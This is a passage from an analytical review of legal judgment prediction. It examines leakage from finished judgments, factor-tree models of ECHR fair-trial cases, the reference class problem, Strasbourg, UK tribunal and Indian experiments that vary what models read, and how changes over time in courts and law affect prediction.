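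The three-way label is a clear improvement, but it does not record compensation or cover cases that never reach judgment. Other datasets lose detail in different ways. For example, the UK employment tribunal data in the next section merge several kinds of result into fewer labels.

### Facts that the court has yet to find

As explained earlier, the facts sections of judgments are a source of leakage. But a developer who removes them has no neutral statement of the facts to use instead, because before the trial there are only the parties' competing versions of events. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, by Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, describes a trial as usually having two stages. The judge or jury first decides which version is correct, and then the judge applies the law to that version.

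Suppose an employee says that her manager dismissed her for reporting a safety fault, and the employer says that she stole from the till. If the tribunal believes her, she has a 90% chance of winning, and if it believes the employer, she has a 10% chance. A model that reads only her account will put her chance at about 90%. But if there is a 60% chance that the tribunal will believe her, her overall chance is much lower:

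0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

*Legal Fact Prediction*, by Liu and colleagues, predicts the court's findings before the judgment, which suits a lawyer before trial, who has the evidence but no findings. In the example, though, a system that picks the more likely account and treats it as settled will still give the employee a 90% chance. To reach 58%, it has to weight the employee's chance under each account by the probability of that account.

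Some of the evidence isn't in any document. Judges assess whether a witness is honest and whether a defendant acted with intent partly by watching people testify. Valvoda and colleagues point out that this is hard even for a judge in the room. They recommend collecting the lawyers' briefs, which contain each side's evidence and arguments. But briefs would not show a model how witnesses behaved in court.

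### A factor tree for fair-trial cases

A different approach is to write out the law by hand and let a program apply it. Collenette and colleagues did this for Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial, using the Court's own published guides. Their model is a tree with the verdict at the top and five issues below it: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the case is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the domestic court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of a defendant. Below these are the abstract factors that decide each issue, and at the bottom are 35 questions for the user. A rule accepts or rejects each node based only on the nodes directly below it.

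One path through the tree deals with delay:

| Layer | Node | How the program settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Was the case conducted in a reasonable time? Did the government cause any unreasonable delays? | The user answers |
| Abstract factor | The case was conducted in a reasonable time | It holds only if both answers favour the government |
| Issue | The case was fair and public | It holds only if this factor and five others hold, including impartiality and access to a court |
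| Verdict | There was no violation of Article 6 | It holds only if this issue and the other four hold |

In *Zarkov v. Serbia*, the government had caused unreasonable delays. The factor therefore fails, and so does the issue. The program then outputs a violation, regardless of the answers on impartiality or interpreters. *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2020) reports that an earlier version of the program gave this result and printed the delay as the reason. A lawyer can check each step of that explanation.

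The weak point of the tree is the questions in its bottom row. "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?" is almost word for word the conclusion its answer is supposed to support. The Court has no fixed limit in years. It considers how complex the case was, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake for the applicant. When the parties disagree about delay, they are disagreeing about the answer to this question, and only the judges can settle it. "Was there equality of arms?", which asks whether each side had a fair chance to present its case, has the same problem. Other questions, such as whether the domestic court pronounced its judgment publicly, usually have an answer on record. The tree formalises how legal conclusions combine into a verdict, but the user still has to reach many of those conclusions.

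Collenette and colleagues expect a lawyer who knows the Convention to answer the questions, and they acknowledge that the model includes no guidance on answering them. They argue that machine learning has the same problem, because someone has to write the description of the facts that a text model reads. This is a fair point, although a lawyer can describe events without deciding whether a delay was unreasonable.

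The program gave the right verdict in 39 of 40 cases, while the 2016 text model by Aletras and colleagues was 84% accurate on its own set of Article 6 cases. But Collenette and colleagues took the answers to the program's questions from published judgments, in which the Court had already said whether a delay was unreasonable. Where a judgment did not mention a point, such as whether the applicant understood the language of the charge, the earlier study assumed that nothing had gone wrong. The result therefore shows that the program combines the Court's findings much as the Court does, but not how often it would give the right verdict if a lawyer answered the questions before judgment.

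The program's one mistake shows how much its result depends on the answers it is given. In *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the researchers had wrongly listed the factor that the government caused no unreasonable delay. Without that factor, the program would have correctly found a violation.

Admissibility is easier to formalise. The same team built a second tree for it, which includes questions that applicants can answer themselves, such as whether they have signed page 13 of the form and whether the application arrived within six months of the final domestic decision. The time limit has been four months since February 2022. Updating the tree for this change means editing one question, while a text model would need new cases to learn from. But some questions still need a legal judgment, such as whether a national court's assessment of the evidence was "grossly inadequate". Fourteen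 lawyers who work with the Court tried the tool, and most thought it would save them time. The team did not test how often its recommendations matched the Court's decisions.

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning for Reasoning*, trained models to fill in the factors automatically, using Strasbourg cases that people had annotated. This could save users a lot of work, but leakage is a risk too if the model reads finished judgments.

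### What a test score tells a judge about one case

In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) ask what a judge learns from a prediction about the case they are deciding. Suppose a model predicted "dismiss" for 100 test cases and the courts dismissed 80 of them, so its precision is 80%. If it now predicts "dismiss" for a new case, that precision does not by itself establish an 80% chance that another competent judge would dismiss the case.

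That conclusion holds only if judges continue to decide on the same grounds, the new cases are the same mix as the test cases, and the model was right for the right reasons. Bex and Prakken argue that even then the 80% describes a group of cases, and applies to a single case only if nothing else relevant is known about it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different rate.

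For example, suppose that all 100 claimants filed late, and 30 of them had medical evidence explaining the delay:

| Test cases where the model predicted "dismiss" | Number | Court dismissed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| No medical evidence | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A judge who has seen a doctor's letter in the file should not rely on the 80% figure, because courts dismissed the claim in only 40% of similar cases. In those cases, the model's prediction of dismissal was wrong more often than right. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing from an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. Someone who knows only the proportions should expect a red ball, but someone who also knows that the blue balls went in last and that nobody mixed them in should expect a blue ball from the top.

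The judge could use the 40% instead, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 30 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Adding a second feature, such as whether the claimant had a lawyer, might leave only a handful of cases. Somebody also has to decide which features are relevant, which Bex and Prakken say amounts to building a model of the legal reasons.

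Many models can also output a probability for each case. Bex and Prakken reply that a model can be highly confident and wrong. This objection is weaker against a model that is well calibrated on later cases. But even a calibrated probability is based only on the information the model received. If the doctor's letter was not part of the input, the judge knows something important that the probability does not reflect.

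They also reject a comparison with medicine, where doctors may consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than they do. The doctor and the program both detect cancer, and a laboratory can check the answer under a microscope. A judge decides a case, while a legal prediction program predicts what a judge would decide, so its prediction can count as correct even when the decision is legally wrong.

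Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist, raised the harder objection that judges who always followed the program might make fewer mistakes in the long run than judges who studied each case. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that there would then be no principled reason against relying on the program if the courts aimed to minimise errors overall. A bank reasons this way about loans because it cares about its total losses, even though an individual customer wants it to consider their circumstances. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that changing this would be a decision for legal policy.

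Sartor's objection also requires a way to count mistakes. Bench-Capon, in *Legal Cases*, argues that there is no independent "fact of the matter" to check a new ruling against, because the ruling itself determines how courts should classify later cases. An appeal or a lasting consensus among lawyers can show that the ruling was wrong. So an experiment could measure how often the program's answers survive appeal, but not how often they match a correct answer that existed beforehand. Accuracy would not help, because if every judge followed the program, it would be 100% accurate however bad its predictions were.

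Bex and Prakken conclude that a judge can learn something only from a program's explanation, and only if it gives legal reasons. So far, text models do poorly at giving such reasons. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) estimated how much each of about 8,000 training cases influenced a model's prediction, and compared this with the precedents that the Strasbourg judges relied on. The highest rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models with better F1 scores did not agree with the judges more. Judges do not cite every case that influenced them, so some mismatch is inevitable, but 0.18 is very low. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) report that legal experts also disagreed with methods that pick out passages of a case to explain a model's output.

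### Holmes, Hart and the client

The idea that law is a kind of prediction is much older than these models. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison, and so pays a lawyer to tell him what the courts are likely to do to him. On this view, a model that forecasts decisions accurately would provide most of what there is to know about the law.

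The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the view of law as a prediction of what courts will do cannot describe how a judge sees the law. A judge who asks what the law requires treats the rule as a reason for the decision and as a standard by which others can criticise it, and is not trying to predict their own decision. Lawyers can often predict rulings because judges treat rules as reasons.

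Hart shows that a forecast of what judges will do is not a legal reason to do it. Bex and Prakken add the statistical point that a forecast based on a test score may not even be a good guide to what other judges would do in the case at hand.

The best defence of prediction is that a client does not need a legal reason to settle. Suppose a claimant could win £50,000 at trial, would spend £8,000 on costs that she cannot recover, and has an offer of £20,000 to settle. Trial is worth more on average than the offer only if her chance of winning is above 56%, because 0.56 × 50,000 − 8,000 = 20,000. If a reliable forecast puts her chance at 40%, she has a good reason to settle. She does not have to justify that choice to the other side, and it does not matter whether the forecast came from legal rules or from the judge's record.

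Hart's objection does not affect this use, and Bex and Prakken limit their conclusions to judges deciding particular cases. In their follow-up paper they say that someone betting on court decisions might well be advised to consult a program, since a gambler often knows only the prediction and the program's record.

The reference class problem still applies to the claimant, though. Her lawyer has read the file and may know about the equivalent of the doctor's letter. The lawyer can also change the odds by adding a claim or finding a witness, but a probability alone doesn't show which to do. A litigation funder choosing among a thousand claims, by contrast, has little information about each one and cares about the average result, so a precision measured on similar claims is close to what it needs.

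## Experiments that change what the model is allowed to read

A model that predicts outcomes well from finished judgments may have learned how courts respond to certain facts, or how courts write once they know the result. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the text the model reads while keeping the cases the same. Much of this work concerns the European Court of Human Rights and grew out of an argument over one paper.

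### The Strasbourg study and its critics

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 584 judgments in English: 250 on Article 3 of the Convention (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half the cases on each article, so guessing would score 50%. They removed the part of each judgment that announces the result and split the rest into its sections. For each section they counted the most common words and phrases of up to four words, and grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine learned a weight for each phrase or topic, and they measured its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation.

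| What the model used | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Circumstances of the case" | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The "circumstances" are the Court's account of what happened between the applicant and the national authorities. The section on the law did much worse, at 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The support is very thin because the law section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases. The researchers say the section is missing when the Court finds a complaint inadmissible, which counts as a non-violation, but the dataset has only 292 non-violations. At least 68 violation cases must therefore have lacked the section, perhaps because the extraction program missed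 it.

"Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights" (Aletras et al., 2016) used published judgments as a stand-in for the applications and the parties' briefs, which the researchers could not access. The paper acknowledges that the Court might have written its account of the facts to fit the outcome, but gives three reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, it cannot openly show bias, and by that stage the parties mostly dispute the legal meaning of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

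Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, found these reasons unconvincing. They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a report on the nutrients on the judge's plate at the time. Judges writing an opinion know which version of the facts supports their ruling, so they can include helpful facts and leave out awkward ones. A court that cannot admit to bias has a reason to hide it. Even if the parties accept the Court's final account, a forecaster needs to know how they described events before the Court wrote it.

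Pasquale and Cashwell also suggest that the 79% could be a coincidence, like the close match between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption. This objection is weaker than their main one, because a chance pattern in nine tenths of the cases will usually fail on the tenth that the researchers held back. Cross-validation does not protect against their main objection, because a pattern that comes from the Court's drafting habits will also appear in the held-back cases, which the same Court drafted.

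The wording of a French judgment can reveal its outcome. According to *The Judge Variable*, when France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que". When it overturns the lower court, it writes "alors que". A program could therefore often identify the outcome by checking for the three extra words, without any knowledge of law. Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*, examined how much of the judge's reasons they needed to mask to imitate a real forecast, and reported an F1 score of 96% for predicting the ruling. But masking the reasons would not necessarily hide a phrase that introduces the appellant's argument, so it is hard to know how much of that score came from such wording.

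### The same cases, described earlier

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured what Pasquale and Cashwell had only argued. When the Strasbourg Court notifies a government of a complaint, usually years before the judgment, it often publishes a "communicated case", a summary of the facts with questions for the government. Medvedeva and colleagues linked these documents to the eventual outcomes and trained each of their models twice on the same cases, once on the communicated cases and once on the facts in the final judgments. They tested each model on cases from the year after its training data ended.

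The three models were a support vector machine and two systems built on the transformer BERT, called H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT. Their macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Text | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Final judgment | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | Communicated case | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| H-BERT | Final judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
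| | Communicated case | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| LEGAL-BERT | Final judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| | Communicated case | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Other researchers usually quote H-BERT's 2019 result, 0.92 against 0.64. That 28-point gap is the largest except for LEGAL-BERT's 30 points in the same year. H-BERT's gap was 16 to 18 points in the three earlier years, and the support vector machine's was 11 to 14 points from 2016 to 2019. So the drop is real and fairly steady over the four years, but 28 points is unusually large.

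In 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores on final judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, found nothing unusual, and called the year an anomaly. The drop remains unexplained, which is a reason for some caution about the other four years.

H-BERT beat the support vector machine by 5 to 13 points on final judgments from 2016 to 2019, but the two were within two points of each other on communicated cases. A researcher who compared them only on final judgments would have wrongly expected H-BERT to be better at forecasting.

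A communicated case gives only the applicant's side. The facts in a judgment are written after the Court has heard from the government, so they cover both sides and are slightly longer (about 2,000 words against 1,800). The score therefore drops both because the model loses wording that gives away the result and because it loses information about the government's case.

Medvedeva and colleagues tested whether length mattered by cutting words from the middle of the judgment facts until they were as short as the communicated cases. The support vector machine did about as well on the shortened facts as on the full ones, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.79 for 2019 and 0.77 compared with 0.78 for 2018. They conclude that the ruling affects how the Court writes the facts. The test supports this less strongly than they suggest, because the shortened text still covers both sides of the dispute.

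Other evidence is mixed. The 100 most heavily weighted phrases averaged 2.5 words in the support vector machine trained on judgments and 1.4 words in the one trained on communicated cases, which fits the idea that the judgment model relies on set phrases. But the forecasting models were noticeably worse at recognising non-violations than violations, as one would expect if their input lacked the government's reply.

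On communicated cases, the support vector machine was right about 68% of the time in 2018 and 67% in 2019, while always answering "violation" would have been right about 60% and 58% of the time. In 2020 it was right about 65% of the time, below the 67% for always answering "violation". *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports 75% accuracy for an earlier system by some of the same researchers, a website that forecasts the Court's decisions from communicated cases. Each month the system trains a new model on everything before that month, including facts from judgments in other cases, and then predicts the month's decisions. The paper gives no base rate, so a larger share of violations could explain some of the advantage over the later system's 65–68%.

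Even a communicated case includes work by the Court. Its staff write the summary, and the questions show which legal issue they see in the complaint. In *Arki v. Hungary*, for example, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. An applicant's own account would probably be harder to predict from. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment by Branting and colleagues on misconduct complaints against American lawyers. Using only the text of the complaint, the weighted F1 for predicting whether the bar association would investigate was at most 0.52. It rose to 0.70 when the model also had the codes that intake staff assigned after reading the complaint.

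Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, trained models on the plaintiffs' complaints in about 10,800 US class actions. The models reached 63% accuracy when given both the facts and the allegations, and up to 67% when given only the allegations. Always guessing that the plaintiffs lose would be right 51% of the time, and human experts who read a sample of the complaints were right 53% of the time. Nearly all the "wins" in this dataset are settlements, so the models mostly predict whether a case will settle or be dismissed. Still, complaints seem to contain some information about the outcome that a model can use.

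Changing what the model read made less difference on Chinese civil cases than on Strasbourg cases. *Legal Fact Prediction* tested whether language models could predict if the court would fully support, partly support or reject each claim. GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time when it read the facts as the judge found them and 50.7% when it read a list of the parties' evidence. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 56.4% and 50.8%. The gap may be small because the researchers prompted these models without training them on the collection, so the models had no chance to learn how these courts phrase a winning or a losing case.

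Most of GPT-4o's gap came from cases in which only the plaintiff had submitted evidence. In those cases, giving it the judge's facts raised its accuracy from 50% to 62%, compared with 51% to 52% when both sides had submitted evidence. But the evidence lists also came from the judgments, and experts had dropped cases with very vague descriptions of the evidence, so a lawyer's actual file could be harder to work with.

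### Hiding the giveaway phrases in tribunal decisions

Researchers cannot make the Strasbourg comparison for most courts, because they cannot get documents from before the decision. British employment tribunals, which decide claims such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, publish their decisions but not the forms in which the claimant and the employer set out their cases. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson and colleagues, July 2026) therefore uses the published decisions but removes suspicious phrases from them. Shortcut learning means that a model scores well by using patterns unrelated to its intended task.

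The dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the other 11.7% had another result, such as an order for more evidence. The language model DeepSeek labelled 32,030 claims for training, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the other 1,128 for testing. All the claims from one decision went into the same set, either training or test. The models read a description of the claim, usually a few words long, and a summary of the facts of about 80 words, but not the judgments themselves.

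Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts. They also marked claims where the text revealed the result, and 289 of the 1,128 claims (26%) got a mark from at least one of them. Every model the team trained did better on the marked claims than on the rest, except one that used single words. Single words are less likely to reveal a result than a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed".

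The best model was a simple one that gives weights to phrases of three consecutive words. The team asked DeepSeek to sort its 5,000 phrases by whether they gave away the result, without showing it the weights, and it flagged 200. One was "claimant failed to", to which the model gave a large weight towards a loss. They then ran three experiments with these 200 phrases:

| What the model read | Macro-F1 |
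|---|---|
| All phrases, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones hidden in testing | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases hidden in both training and testing | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students with the same text | about 51 |

Given the proportions of outcomes in the whole dataset, always guessing "loss" would give a macro-F1 of about 22. Four per cent of the phrases were therefore enough to achieve most of the full model's gain over that baseline and to beat the human experts. Hiding those phrases only at test time lowered the score by 1.4 points, which shows that the original model had been using them. Retraining without them recovered about half of that drop, leaving the model 0.65 points below the original.

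The students who served as human experts were advised to spend about a minute and a half per claim, and they saw none of the 32,030 labelled examples from which the model learned what tends to happen in these tribunals. Macro-F1 also gives the small "other" category a third of the total weight. The result shows that a trained model is better than a specialist at sorting 80-word summaries, a task no lawyer has to do in practice.

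Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they audit them first. They argue that a model uses phrases that give away the result when they are present but can rely on other information when they are not, since the score did not collapse when the model was retrained without them. They recommend checking whether the most heavily weighted phrases reveal results, whether scores are higher on claims that contain such phrases, and whether performance holds up when the phrases are removed. They would prefer to use the parties' original forms but cannot get them.

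The argument that the 61.62 comes from legitimate information depends on the list of 200 phrases containing nearly all the giveaways. If the list misses many, the retrained model may have switched from the flagged giveaways to others.

A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked the list by each judging only 30 phrases, without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 22 phrases (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 20 (67%) and with the professor on 16 (53%). These results are weak. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a reviewer who called every phrase a giveaway would also have agreed with it on 20, and one who tossed a coin would have agreed on about 15.

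Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues and can tolerate some wrong entries. They are right about the wrong entries, which would mainly affect the 56.07 figure. At least two of the flagged phrases look like wrong entries. "Unauthorised deduction from" is part of the usual name for an unpaid wages claim, and a claimant could write it on the first form. "Sought to amend" describes a step both parties know about before the decision. If such phrases help predict outcomes, they do so partly for legitimate reasons, so results based on the flagged phrases overstate how much leakage alone can achieve.

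Coverage is the bigger problem, because the check barely tested whether DeepSeek had missed phrases that hint at the outcome. Only 10 of the 30 phrases checked came from the 4,800 it had not flagged. If one in ten of those 4,800 hinted at the outcome, the model could still read 480 such phrases, more than twice as many as the researchers removed. Overlapping phrases can also leave hints in the text. "The claimant failed to show" contains three phrases of three words each, and hiding "claimant failed to" leaves "the claimant failed" and "failed to show" in place unless they are also on the list.

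### What hiding words cannot remove

The summaries come from the judgments. To make them, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024, *The CLC-UKET Dataset*) started with 52,339 tribunal decisions and dropped those only one page long, many of which record a withdrawn claim or an employer who never responded. That left 19,090. GPT-4 then extracted the facts, claims, outcome and reasons from each. They call the task prediction because the predicting model sees only the facts and claims, without explicit statements of the outcome.

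But GPT-4 had the whole decision as input when it selected the facts, and the judge had already chosen which facts to write down. Suppose an employer sacked a worker for theft after an investigation. A tribunal that finds the dismissal fair will probably describe the interviews, the evidence and the appeal hearing. One that finds it unfair may focus instead on a witness whom nobody interviewed. A summary of either decision could contain no giveaway phrases and still point clearly to the result. This is Pasquale and Cashwell's objection, and removing 200 phrases doesn't answer it.

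Removing phrases probably understates the effect of hindsight, because it leaves the choice of facts and any unflagged phrases untouched, while replacing the judgment with an earlier document probably overstates it, because the earlier document also contains less information. The drop was less than one point in the tribunals, where phrases were removed, and usually between 11 and 18 points for the support vector machine and H-BERT in Strasbourg, where an earlier document was used. The courts and models also differ, and the true effect of hindsight in the tribunals could be anywhere in a wide range. The larger drop is the better guide for someone deciding whether to bring a claim, since they have neither the judge's wording nor the other side's evidence.

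Only a test on the parties' original forms would settle the matter, and it wouldn't need many cases. A researcher could train a model on masked summaries of published decisions, obtain the forms for a few hundred claims, and compare the model's score on those forms with the 61.62.

### Teaching a model to ignore the cues

Researchers can train a model so that it cannot use certain words, instead of deleting them. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, on a dataset of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. They first looked for cues with no legal meaning and found some. Of the roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were complaints that the Court had declared inadmissible, which the dataset labels "no violation". Their facts sections almost always begin with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality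 and lawyer. In other cases that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" was therefore a strong sign of an inadmissible complaint, and adding it to the facts of a violation case could flip the model's prediction.

Paragraph numbers were another cue. In admissible cases, the extra section comes before the facts, so the paragraph numbers in the facts start higher. A model trained with the numbers had a macro-F1 of 81.2. When Santosh and colleagues removed the numbers from the test cases only, its score fell to 51.2. When they removed them from the training cases as well, the score was 82.7. Like the tribunal model, this one recovered after retraining, although it had depended far more on its shortcut.

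This finding may also affect the comparison between 0.92 and 0.64. Medvedeva and colleagues counted complaints that the Court found inadmissible on their merits as non-violations, and their H-BERT model read only the first eight facts of each case, where the standard sentence would appear. If their judgment texts follow the same pattern, part of the 0.92 comes from recognising a type of document. The communicated cases would not contain this cue, because they all have the same format. Medvedeva and colleagues did not test for this effect. It would be a trivial form of leakage and would show little about whether judges shape the facts to fit their rulings.

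To remove cues that they could not simply delete, Santosh and colleagues used adversarial training. They trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words and short phrases, took out the words the trees relied on, trained new trees and repeated the process. An expert on the Court then went through the words and marked those with no legal relevance. The main model has one part that turns the text into a list of numbers and another that predicts the outcome from those numbers. They added further parts that try to guess the cues from the same numbers, such as which country the complaint is against. The part that reads the text learns to make this quantity as small as possible:

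error on the outcome − λ × error on the cues

The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages the cues. The error on the cues has a minus sign, so the model scores better in training when its numbers don't reveal the country. If they don't, the outcome predictor cannot use the country. Santosh and colleagues applied this method to the country, the length of the facts and the expert's list of words.

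Adversarial training barely changed the score, which was 81.5 compared with 82.7 for the model that had only lost its paragraph numbers. To test whether the models relied on what a lawyer would consider important, an expert marked the relevant paragraphs in a small set of cases. If the expert marked eight, the match rate was the share of them among the eight paragraphs that most influenced the model. Random choice would match 28%. The original model matched 30%, the one without paragraph numbers 32%, and the one with adversarial training 34%.

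Watson and colleagues argue that a recovered score indicates useful information. Santosh and colleagues found that their model also kept its score after they masked the shortcuts they had identified, but the paragraphs it relied on matched the expert's choices only slightly better than random paragraphs did. They suspect that it had partly shifted to other cues they had not found. One expert's markings are an imperfect standard, and measures of what influences a neural network are unreliable, so the model may have relied on relevant text more than these figures suggest. Still, a stable score after masking is weak evidence that the remaining information is legally relevant.

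Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Santosh and colleagues treat the respondent country as a distraction, because a judge should not find a violation based on who the respondent is. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately kept names and places in their data, because some countries violate certain rights more often and the respondent country is known before the judgment. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, since a forecaster may use any information available before the judgment, even if it is legally irrelevant, while a model meant to reflect legal reasoning has to exclude the country even though using it isn't leakage.

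### "Realistic" tests in India

In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tried to limit language models to what a judge of the Supreme Court of India would have at the hearing. They used a classifier to sort the sentences of judgments by their role. They gave the models the facts alone, then added statutes and precedents, then the rulings of lower courts, and finally the lawyers' arguments. GPT-3.5's F1 score was 0.70 with the facts alone, 0.70 after adding statutes and precedents, 0.72 after adding the lower courts' rulings, and 0.74 after adding the arguments.

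These are the right kinds of information, but all of it came from the finished judgment, so it included only the statutes and precedents the Court had chosen to cite and the arguments it had chosen to report. A lawyer preparing an appeal knows the law in general, but not which cases the Court will discuss. The experiment therefore shows how much each part of a judgment adds to classification.

*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Indian appeals. The model was right 51% to 54% of the time when it read only the facts. Its best result, 67%, came from summaries of whole judgments together with the statutes they cite. But the instruction for writing the summaries asked for the "Ruling by Present Court (Decision)", so the input was supposed to contain the answer, which makes 67% a low score as well as an unreliable measure of prediction. According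 to the abstract, the added legal material significantly improved on facts alone, but adding statutes and precedents to the facts lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.1% to 50.6% on one set of cases and from 53.7% to 52.6% on the other.

An Indian test could avoid most of these problems by using the judgment under appeal, which exists before the Supreme Court hears the case. The German and Brazilian studies in Medvedeva and McBride's survey used lower-court decisions in this way. The judge who writes a lower court's judgment also knows a result, but it is the result of the earlier case, which the person deciding whether to appeal knows too.

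## Tests across time: when judges, laws and cases change

Even a model that uses only the information a lawyer has before the ruling can fail if the court has changed since the decisions it was trained on. New judges join, legislators and courts change the law, different kinds of cases arrive, and judges start to write differently. Each of these changes can make old decisions a poor guide to new ones, and retraining the model corrects for some of them better than others.

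### Four kinds of change

Retirements and deaths let President Franklin Roosevelt appoint eight new justices to the US Supreme Court between 1937 and 1943. Only two members of the 1936 Court remained, so a model of that Court would mostly have been a model of justices who had left. Judges who stay can also change their views. *The dynamics of ideology drift among U.S. Supreme Court justices* reports that the positions of recent justices have been fairly stable, except for Chief Justice John Roberts, who has moved towards the centre.

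The law can change while the judges stay the same. In June 1936 the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four, following a precedent from 1923. In March 1937 the same nine justices upheld a similar law from Washington State, again by five to four, and overruled the precedent. Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides. A forecast based on past votes would have missed this, because every justice had voted on almost the same question nine months earlier. One clue was that New York had not asked the Court to reconsider the precedent in its 1936 filings, but a table of votes doesn't record that.

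New statutes cause a similar problem. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine created offences of collaborating with and aiding the aggressor state, and martial law altered procedural deadlines. Models had no earlier prosecutions for the new offences to learn from.

When a legal rule changes, a model has plenty of cases under the old rule but very few under the new one. Santosh and colleagues call this a "cold start" in their paper on legal argumentation. They also quote Berman and Hafner, who wrote in 1995 that a precedent can weaken until a skilful lawyer could reasonably predict that courts will stop following it. A model that gives every past case equal weight cannot detect this weakening.

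The mix of cases can also change. The US Supreme Court decided about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990, and fewer than 90 a term from then until 2015. Its shift from mostly affirming to mostly reversing may partly reflect its taking fewer cases in which it agrees with the court below. Ukraine lost courts in occupied territory from 2014, which changed where the country's decisions came from.

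The wording of judgments can also change. Until 2019 France's Cour de cassation wrote each judgment as one long sentence, with clauses beginning "attendu que" ("whereas"). It then moved to ordinary sentences in numbered paragraphs. A program that relied on the old phrases to recognise outcomes would have lost many of its cues, even though the judges and the law were the same.

A drop in accuracy on later cases does not show which of these changes caused it. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how much compensation the Strasbourg court awards for suffering, helps test whether the mix of cases is responsible. Its test set contains the latest 2,897 judgments, from which an algorithm picks 1,000 to match the make-up of the earlier cases. If a model does well on these and badly on the other 1,897, an unfamiliar mix of cases is a better explanation than the passage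 of time.

### Predicting the Supreme Court term by term

A random split can hide all four changes. Walk-forward testing avoids this by keeping cases in chronological order. Researchers train a model on all cases before a certain date, predict the next batch, record the score, add that batch to the training data and repeat.

Katz and colleagues tested their model on about 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions and more than 240,000 votes by individual justices. They used the first 25 years of data, starting in 1791, only for training, and predicted every term from 1816 through the one that began in October 2014.

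The model is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The final training table had one row for each vote and 1,501 columns. Most columns are yes-or-no facts about the case, such as whether it came from a particular court. Others summarise past behaviour, including how often the justice has voted to reverse, how often they dissent, and how far their usual political direction is from that of the lower court's ruling. These summaries let the model adjust as a justice's voting gradually changes.

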